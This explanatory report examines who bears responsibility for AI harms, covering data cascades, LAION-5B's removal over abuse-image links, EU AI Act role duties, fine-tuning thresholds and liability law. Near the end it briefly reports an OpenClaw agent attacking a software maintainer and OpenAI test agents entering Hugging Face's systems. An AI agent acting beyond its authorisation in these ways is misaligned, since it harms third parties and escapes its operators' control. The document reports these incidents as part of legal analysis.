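*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "data cascade" for a flaw in data that sets off further problems, which build up over time. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in mid-2020: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The practitioners all worked in fields where errors can do serious harm, such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Most of them (92%) had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

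| Source of the cascade | Share of practitioners | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data | 54.7% | Weather shifts a road camera, and the system stops detecting traffic violations |
| Developers lack knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A team predicts where poachers will strike from data that omits most past attacks |
| The people involved have conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Partners who collect the data have other priorities and little training in it |
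| Organisations document data poorly for one another | 20.8% | A team has to discard all or part of a dataset |

The most common kind of cascade could take two to three years to appear, and almost always appeared once the system was in use. The people who could have spotted the fault often became involved too late. In the poaching project, the developers learned what their data lacked only after wildlife patrollers disputed the finished model's predictions.

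Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that developers could often have avoided cascades by acting early. They rarely did, partly because the field rewards people for building models and not for careful work on data. University courses tend to use small, clean datasets, while 74% of interviewees had to collect data from scratch. The study's percentages are shares of interviewees who recalled such trouble, not of AI projects that suffer it, and the study predates the boom in generative AI. Many of these teams gathered data with partners instead of buying it, so they could at least ask where it came from, whereas a vendor that buys hiring records may know less about their origin.

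### Who knows and who decides

Data providers differ in what they know and control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes platforms that collect data from their own users from aggregators that assemble and label large datasets. A platform has the fewest excuses, because it knows what it told its users and can stop collecting. An aggregator, like the data provider in the hiring example, did not witness the original events, but it can question its sources and refuse to buy from them. The publisher of a free dataset chooses the sources and filters, but often doesn't know who downloads the dataset and cannot recall the copies.

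Labelling firms follow a client's instructions, and their workers see the data most closely but may be unable to act on problems they notice. In February 2026, workers at Sama, a labelling firm in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they had to review footage from Meta's camera glasses showing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. According to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, they had no way to flag footage that they thought had been captured without consent, and could not refuse the work without risking their jobs. Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. Futurism's *X-Rated Specs* quotes one worker: "If you start asking questions, you are gone."

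Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months of the newspaper reports, and Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice of redundancy. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that no one had told it of any failure, and a labour organiser accused Meta of retaliating against the workers for speaking out. The public evidence does not establish why Meta ended the contract, but other data workers could easily take the job losses as a warning.

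The people in the footage had even less control. Customers sued Meta in California in March, alleging that it had advertised the glasses as private while sending recordings to contractors. *'Feeding the beast'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs widened the case in August to include bystanders, who never bought the glasses and may not have known about the recording. Meta denies the allegations, which no court has ruled on, and says that it filters the data to help remove identifying information.

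Data workers in richer countries report similar obstacles. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with a target time for each task thought it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union and a campaign group ran the survey, so it may have attracted workers with grievances. But the findings suggest that even workers who recognise a fault may not have time to describe it.

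Subcontracting also makes it harder for data workers to raise complaints. Their manager usually works for the labelling firm, while the client decides what data to collect, so a complaint has to pass through a firm that depends on the client's business. Deng and colleagues found that AI practitioners have begun to consult data workers, though often with difficulty. A simple remedy would be a button that sends a doubtful item straight to the client's privacy staff, and a contract term that protects workers who use it.

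### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, publishes free datasets for AI research. LAION-5B contained links to about 5.8 billion images on the public web and their captions, but not the images themselves. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, funded the dataset's development and trained models on a filtered part of it.

LAION knew its automatic filters might miss images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023) quotes a 2021 message in which its lead engineer said LAION had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, a website that hosted the dataset. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

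Google was more cautious with a smaller LAION dataset, which it had used to train its image generator Imagen. Fortune (2023) reports that Google audited the data, found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and decided in 2022 not to release the model. The audit shows that a company using free data could examine that data before releasing a product.

David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory later examined LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He took links that LAION's own software had rated unsafe and used a matching service to compare the images with digital fingerprints of known CSAM. A Canadian child-protection centre, which can legally view such material, checked the matches. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

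LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it first heard of the findings from the press, a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers had reported the links to child-protection organisations. LAION's complaint is still fair, because an earlier private warning would have let it withdraw the dataset sooner.

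Over the following months, LAION compared its dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. It also removed links to family photographs and other personal pictures of children. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. On 30 August 2024, LAION published a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion links. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links to suspected abuse images, but fingerprint matching can find only images already identified.

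LAION could probably have found many of the links earlier. It had calculated fingerprints for its images in early 2023, to protect the dataset from tampering, and was already a partner of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organisation. The foundation's lists alone would not have been enough, because they matched only 18 links, while the Canadian centre's matched 1,129. Thiel told 404 Media that LAION's original filters were a genuine attempt but "not nearly enough", and that LAION did not appear to have consulted child-safety experts when it designed them. LAION now recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web use lists like the foundation's and the centre's.

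The other companies involved mostly attributed responsibility to others. Stability AI said that another firm, Runway, had released one widely used version of Stable Diffusion, and that its own models used filtered data. Hugging Face said that users were responsible for the content they uploaded. In its legal disclaimer, LAION says that it is not responsible for the content it links to. When the dataset was taken down, no legal precedent established who is responsible when a scraping tool collects illegal images.

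Outsiders found the problem, which harmed children. An official at the Canadian centre told 404 Media that offenders could use an image generator to make new pictures of a known victim, even decades after the abuse. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models companies had already trained on it or the copies other people kept.

### What the law asks about data

The EU's AI Act places its main duty about data on the provider of the finished system, which in the hiring example is the vendor. This duty, in Article 10, applies to high-risk systems, which include tools for selecting job applicants. The provider must ensure that the data used to train and test the system are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and consider where the data came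 from and how people labelled them. Article 10 does not itself oblige the data supplier to answer the vendor's questions.

Builders of general-purpose models have separate duties. Kochetkov (2026) explains in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that Article 53 requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out. Owners cannot inspect the training data to check whether a builder respected their opt-out, so the summary is their only routine source of information. The summary would be of little use to the job applicants, because it would not cover the hiring records that the vendor added later.

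Copyright disputes in the United States have also placed responsibility on the company that trains the model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California ruled in 2025 that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, which the law allows without the owner's permission. But the court held that acquiring pirated books and keeping them in a central library was not fair use, so Anthropic had to answer for where its copies came from, even though other people had pirated the books first. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a court in Delaware rejected the fair use defence, partly because it recognised a market for licensing training data.

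Responsibility is easier to assign in copyright cases than in most disputes about data, because the unlawful copying is itself the wrong. Authors who sued over copied books did not have to trace a harmful decision back through the model to a particular book. But a rejected applicant who blames skewed records has to show that the records affected the ranking.

Even copyright gives individuals limited help. Kochetkov examined forty laws, rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and found none that creates a general duty to acknowledge authors whose works trained an AI model. Individuals who complain directly may also meet resistance. When a German photographer asked LAION in 2023 to exclude his pictures, it billed him $979, saying his copyright claim was unjustified.

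### Can data providers foresee how others will use their data?

Data providers can object that they do not know what their customers will build. This is a case of the Collingridge dilemma. Ethical problems are easiest to fix early in a technology's development, when its effects are hard to predict, but by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. Data providers work at that early stage. LAION, for example, could not have listed every product that someone might build with five billion captioned links.

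But some faults do not depend on how anyone uses the data. Images of child abuse do not belong in any training dataset. Even without knowing who the buyer is, a data provider can also find out where its records came from, whether the people in them agreed to their use and which groups the records leave out. The managers in the hiring example knew before they sold their records that the records favoured younger people.

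Suppliers can also easily foresee many uses of their data. LAION strongly advises against using its datasets in industry, but acknowledges in the same announcement that companies often train models on datasets of this kind. A publisher that expects people to ignore its warning cannot rely on the warning alone. The hiring data provider has an even weaker excuse, because the obvious reason to buy CVs matched with interview decisions is to predict such decisions.

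However, holding data providers responsible for every foreseeable harm would have drawbacks. LAION says that a non-profit with limited resources cannot clean up the public web by itself. If it were liable for every bad link, it might stop publishing, and companies would rely more on private datasets that outsiders cannot check. Thiel was able to find the abuse images because LAION-5B was public.

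It is more reasonable to expect the publisher of a free dataset to check it against lists of known illegal material before release, respond quickly to reports and withdraw the data when necessary. On the evidence, LAION did only the last of these in time. A company that sells data can charge for more thorough checks and ask its customers what they plan to build, so it can fairly be expected to give them a written account of the faults it knows about. A data worker who has no safe way to report a problem can be held to little more than labelling carefully.

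## Which duties does regulation give to model builders, integrators and deployers?

The EU's AI Act places few duties on a company that only sells hiring records. Most of its duties fall on the companies that build, sell and use the finished technology, and depend on each company's role. In the hiring example, the model builder is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built its own ranking tool would be both provider and deployer.

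The builder's duties are already in force, but the duties for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026.

| Role | Main duties | Articles | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (the builder) | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 53 | August 2025 |
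| Provider of a high-risk system (the vendor) | Manage risks, check the data, document the system, write instructions, allow for human oversight, test accuracy and robustness, monitor the system after sale | 9–15, 17, 43, 72 | December 2027 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (the employer) | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, report risks, inform the people affected | 26 | December 2027 |

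### What each party has to do

The builder must give the vendor documentation without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical design, how to integrate it, and the type, origin and preparation of the training data. The list does not mention bias test results, so a builder could apparently comply without telling the vendor how its model treats older people's CVs.

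Builders of the most powerful models have further duties under Article 55, because these models could do serious harm across the EU, which the Act calls "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Below that level, a builder that releases its model free of charge under an open licence does not have to give the vendor the documentation that Article 53 otherwise requires.

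The vendor's duties address the harm much more directly. It must look for ways the ranking tool could discriminate, check the training data for bias and design the tool so that people can oversee it. In the instructions, it must also tell the employer, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups. An employer should therefore be able to find out how the tool performs for older applicants before using it.

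Before selling a hiring tool, the vendor must do its own conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve outside assessors, according to the European Union's official text of the omnibus. An engineer who confused equal pass rates with equal opportunity when building a hiring tool could therefore also be the person who certifies it.

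A vendor's tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026. Pointing a recruiter to relevant data may count as preparation, but giving a specific recommendation does not. A tool that ranks and filters candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision.

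The employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is being used. A public employer, such as a city council, must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27), but most private employers need not. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the tool's part in the decision (Article 86).

On paper, the vendor would then tell the employer how the tool treats older applicants, and the employer would report problems back. Brown recommended this kind of two-way exchange in his explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute. But Article 26 does not specifically require the employer to compare rejection rates by age. The vendor could fill this gap by calling for the comparison in its instructions, which the employer would have to follow.

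### How a company becomes the provider

Companies can change roles after a sale. Under the current rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that rebranded the vendor's tool would become its provider even if it left the software unchanged, although a contract could allocate the obligations differently.

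A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the system's purpose, without altering the model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in the personnel department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary employers into providers.

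A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer later adds performance reviews and attendance records to evaluate staff for promotion, along with a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes are probably substantial. Schnurr is less sure about a retailer that uses the tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off using a setting the vendor supplied. He also leaves open whether a vendor substantially modifies the tool by replacing its underlying language model with a newer version.

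Who is responsible depends largely on what the original assessment covered. In the hiring example, a strict cut-off can magnify a small age bias. If the vendor assessed its tool only with generous cut-offs, an employer that let through only 5% of applicants might become the provider, with duties it could not meet. If the assessment included strict cut-offs, the vendor would remain responsible. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the assessment, and so influence who has to reassess the system later.

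When another company becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that role for the system but must help the new one. Under the omnibus, this help includes sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

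The Commission's draft guidelines would give suppliers another reason to make such statements. Mayer Brown reports that a system would count as high-risk if its provider presented it as suitable for general use without excluding high-risk uses. If the supplier of a general assistant ruled out hiring in its terms, an employer that still used it to rank applicants would become the provider and could not demand the supplier's help under this rule.

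### Does fine-tuning make the vendor a model provider?

The vendor might also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with duties like the builder's, if it fine-tunes the language model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

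A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the words or parts of words that the model reads, counted again each time it rereads them. Suppose the builder's model has 70 billion weights and read 15 trillion tokens. The vendor has 2 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each and trains the model on them three times, for a total of 6 billion tokens.

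| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threshold (one third of that) | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| The vendor's fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The vendor used only 0.04% as much computation as the builder, so it does not become a model provider. It would need about 1.7 billion CVs to reach the threshold.

But the vendor may not know how much computation the builder used. The builder must report this figure to the authorities on request, but the Commission's list of what the builder must give the vendor does not mention it. If the vendor can't estimate the figure, the Commission applies a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The model in the example is not presumed to have systemic risk, so its threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22 operations, and about 26 million CVs would be enough to reach it.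 This is 63 times lower than the threshold that would apply if the vendor could find out the builder's figure.

Fine-tuning through an API complicates the question further. The Commission says control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. In the hiring example, the weights stay on the builder's servers, so the builder might count as the one who modified the model.

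The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. A vendor whose modification did reach it would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. The amount of computation used is a poor guide to the risk of discrimination, because brief fine-tuning can teach a model to prefer younger applicants. The Act addresses that risk through the vendor's duties as the provider of a high-risk system, which apply however much computation it used.

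### What applies today

The Commission has been able to fine builders of general-purpose models since August 2026. Builders have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The law firm Steptoe notes that the omnibus left most transparency duties in place from August 2026. The vendor of a new chatbot that interviews job applicants must therefore make sure the applicants know they are dealing with AI. These duties do not affect a tool that ranks CVs in the background. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to support AI literacy, but the omnibus kept a weaker version of it.

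The high-risk rules for hiring tools were due to apply from August 2026. The omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so it is delayed too. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

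Many hiring tools may remain exempt from the rules even after December 2027. A high-risk system already on the market before that deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. According to the omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If the vendor supplied its tool to one employer in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design to others without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

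Discrimination law would still protect the applicants, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to leave unfair tools unchanged. A vendor that substantially redesigned such a tool would lose the exemption and have to comply with the high-risk rules.

One helpful change in the omnibus, already in force, lets deployers and providers of any AI system process specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. The Act used to allow this only for providers of high-risk systems. An employer could now use such data to check its results for racial bias if no other data would do, but the new rule does not require it to check. Age does not count as specially protected data.

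### Other ways to divide the duties

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

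Colorado's new AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Colorado now requires less of companies in advance than the EU does, but makes it harder for them to shift liability to others. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that developers and deployers can be liable for unlawful discrimination in proportion to their fault. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they cannot shift this responsibility by contract. The hiring vendor could not, for example, make the employer promise to cover the cost of the vendor's own violations. The advantage of the EU approach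 is that the vendor knows beforehand that it must test the tool, whereas a fault-based rule divides responsibility only after someone has been harmed.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, distinguishes companies that develop AI from those that use it to offer products or services. Both have duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool only on its own applicants would probably be a "user" and have fewer duties than in the EU, even though it makes the final hiring decision.

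The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These commitments might make a large model builder more careful, but they do not bind a small hiring vendor or an employer.

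### Can the parties meet their duties?

Critics of the EU's approach object that it gives duties to companies that lack the knowledge to carry them out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if the responsible party has knowledge and control. The hiring vendor must answer for a tool whose underlying model it cannot inspect. A small employer may have to rely almost entirely on the vendor's instructions, and the vendor on the builder's documentation. If that documentation is wrong, the vendor and the employer could both follow the rules and still discriminate.

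The Act's main safeguard is to make suppliers share what they know. Besides the builder's documentation, Article 25(4) requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The omnibus added AI models to the supplies covered and made breaches punishable by fines. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally backed tighter rules of this kind in March. The vendor could use Article 25(4) to ask for the results of the builder's bias tests, or for enough access to run its own.

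But the vendor may have to accept whatever terms a much larger builder offers, because the vendor would break the law by having no agreement. The Commission's AI Office may publish model contract terms, which small vendors could cite in negotiations, but using them would be voluntary.

The limits of the duty are also unclear. Article 25(4) covers suppliers of systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, but does not mention data, so the seller of the hiring records might argue that it need not answer the vendor's questions. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. The article does not specify how a builder could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model's weights.

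The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE, 2025), a think tank that also published Schnurr's paper, criticises the Act for barely considering the cloud and model platforms that host many models. These platforms could be well placed to monitor risks and share information, but under the Commission's guidelines, a builder that uploads its model to someone else's website remains the provider. Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series that included Schnurr's paper, though they are not responsible for its conclusions.

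Supervision is divided too. In the hiring example, the AI Office would oversee the builder, while national authorities would oversee the vendor and the employer. An authority that found age bias at the employer might have to ask the AI Office to investigate the model. If companies in the same group had developed both the model and the tool, the AI Office would supervise both.

AI agents are even harder to fit into these roles. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes that systems have clear boundaries and stable risks, and that the people involved have well-defined roles. If the employer gives an agent access to its email and personnel files and asks it to arrange interviews for a vacancy, the agent might rank the applicants on its own initiative. Schnurr points out that the rule on changing a system's purpose fits such cases badly, because no company deliberately chose the high-risk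 use.

Linked systems cause a similar problem even without an agent. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses one vendor's system to score patients' risk before surgery and another's to warn if they get worse afterwards. The alarm system adjusts its thresholds according to the risk scores. The first vendor then updates its system with data from more recent patients, as its original assessment had allowed. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system may work less well because its vendor never tested it with the new scores. Neither system by itself has undergone a substantial modification, so it is unclear who has to reassess the combination.

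The Commission has begun to address these problems. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems extend to linked systems and agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The employer's agent could therefore fall under the rules once it ranked applicants, but the guidelines would not by themselves make clear which company was the provider.

Under the Commission's final transparency guidelines, adopted in July 2026, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is AI and who it is acting for, Mayer Brown reports. Such a disclosure could have shown who was running the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer. But the duty to build in the disclosure falls on the agent's provider, and someone who runs an open-source agent may be able to remove it.

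## Who pays when an AI system has done harm?

Regulators can fine a vendor that breaks the AI Act, but the money goes to the state, and the rejected applicants usually have to sue for compensation. Whether they get it depends on what they must legally prove and whether the company that owes the money can pay.

### What an injured person has to prove

The general rules are easiest to see in a case of physical injury, because job discrimination has its own laws and courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the vendor built it on another company's language model. The tool ranks a man having a heart attack as non-urgent, and the delay leaves him with permanent heart damage.

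To win in negligence, the patient must prove, for each defendant, that it failed to take the care it owed him and that this failure caused his injury. He might argue that the vendor never tested the tool on patients with unusual symptoms, and that the hospital told its nurses to follow the ranking without questioning it. Each defendant can answer that it was careful, or that its mistake made no difference because of what the others did. The patient also may not know who supplied the model.

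The unpredictability of AI is a weaker defence than it seems. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They argue that once there are published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions, further harm of that kind is foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a vendor that knows triage tools sometimes rank urgent patients too low can't excuse itself by saying that no one could have predicted the error for a particular patient.

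Under strict liability, the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless, so a vendor that ran every reasonable test can still lose the case. The patient must prove his injury and its cause. In cases about defective products, where strict liability is common, he must also prove the defect.

Joint and several liability applies when more than one company is liable for the same harm. The patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays has to recover the others' shares itself. Suppose a court awards him €200,000 and holds the vendor 70% responsible and the model builder 30%, but the vendor is bankrupt and uninsured. He can still collect the full €200,000 from the model builder, including the vendor's €140,000 share.

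| Rule | The builder pays | The patient receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €200,000 | €200,000 |

Joint and several liability moves the risk of one company's bankruptcy from the patient to the other companies, but it does not help him prove that the builder is liable.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) holds the makers of defective software strictly liable. It applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A warning in the manual that the triage tool can make mistakes would not make an otherwise defective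 tool safe.

| Party | Can the patient sue it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, even if the defect lies in the language model it built into the tool |
| Model builder | Yes, if its model was defective and made the tool defective |
| Importer | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Data provider | Probably not, if it only sold a set of records |
| Hospital | Not for merely using the tool, but yes if it developed the tool itself or substantially modified it |

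The data provider's position is uncertain because the European Union's directive does not mention training data. Its recitals, which explain its aims, exclude information from the definition of a product, but they treat a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system. A company may therefore be more likely to be held liable for streaming faulty data to a finished product than for selling a faulty dataset once.

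If the vendor and the builder are both liable, they are jointly and severally liable. Neither can reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the hospital's carelessness, or exclude its liability to him by contract. Unlike the vendor, the builder has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished tool or from the vendor's instructions. A builder of a general-purpose model may be able to use this defence often, since the vendor decided to use the model for triage.

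People who publish free, open-source software outside any business are not liable under the directive. If the vendor builds such software into its tool, the vendor is liable for the software's defects.

The directive also helps the patient get evidence. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the evidence consisted of thousands of test results.

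If the vendor does not comply, the court presumes that the tool was defective. It also presumes a defect if the tool obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules could probably trigger this presumption once those rules apply. If the tool was defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

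Sometimes a vendor discloses everything and its experts still cannot explain the ranking. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, and the court will then presume it. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules undercut Matthias's argument that it is unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for machines that learn. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An engineer's lack of training is therefore no defence. Courts will have to decide whether a manufacturer is liable when a model fails in a way that no one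 yet knew how to test for.

### What the directive leaves out

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves give anyone a claim, so the older applicants cannot use the directive just because the hiring tool ranked them lower. An applicant who became clinically depressed after many rejections would have suffered a harm the directive covers, but would still have to persuade a court that an unfair ranking made the tool unsafe.

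The applicants would have to rely mainly on discrimination law. Under EU rules, an employer must disprove discrimination once an applicant has established facts that suggest it. But applicants who know only that they were rejected may have no such facts, and the rules were written with employers in mind, not software vendors.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more. The Commission gave discrimination by AI recruitment tools as an example of what it would cover. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, the proposal dealt with the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, let courts presume that a provider's or deployer's fault had led to the AI system's output. An applicant who proved that the vendor had skipped a required bias test might not have had to show how the test would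 have changed his ranking. He would still have had to prove the vendor's fault, so this was not strict liability.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split over whether to revive it in a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens said that when a phone charger explodes, "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages", and wanted a new law to cover the testing and development of AI too. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

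The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that the members who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss, of the centre-right.

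The incident that revived the dispute shows one of those gaps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, the website that had hosted LAION's dataset. Such an incident can lead to a fine under the AI Act, but the Act gives the injured company no claim for damages. The new product liability directive would not help Hugging Face either, because only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it covers only products that have reached the market or entered service. Hugging Face would have to rely on ordinary national law, such as negligence.

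### Vendor or employer?

In the United States, the lawsuit against Workday is testing whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring. Federal law bans discrimination by employers, their agents and employment agencies, but does not mention software vendors. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that, according to the complaint, employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting applicants to software that did more than apply criteria they had set. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find jobs for people.

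Before the ruling, the court asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected everyone who had attended a historically black college. An employer unaware of this could say it never intended to discriminate, and the vendor could say it was not the employer. Treating the vendor as an agent closes this gap. The court wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

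The applicants claim disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. They must identify a specific hiring practice and show that it caused a statistical disparity between groups. Under a common rule of thumb, a pass rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign. When the hiring vendor's engineer deleted the dates from her records, 16% of older applicants and 34% of younger ones got through, so the older group's rate was 47% of the younger group's. The court dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, because being aware of an effect is not the same as intending it.

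Several rulings in 2026 made it easier to sue the vendor. In March, according to the trade publication HR Dive, Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In June she let claims under California law proceed. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Workday is directly liable for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers are liable. In July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age claims.

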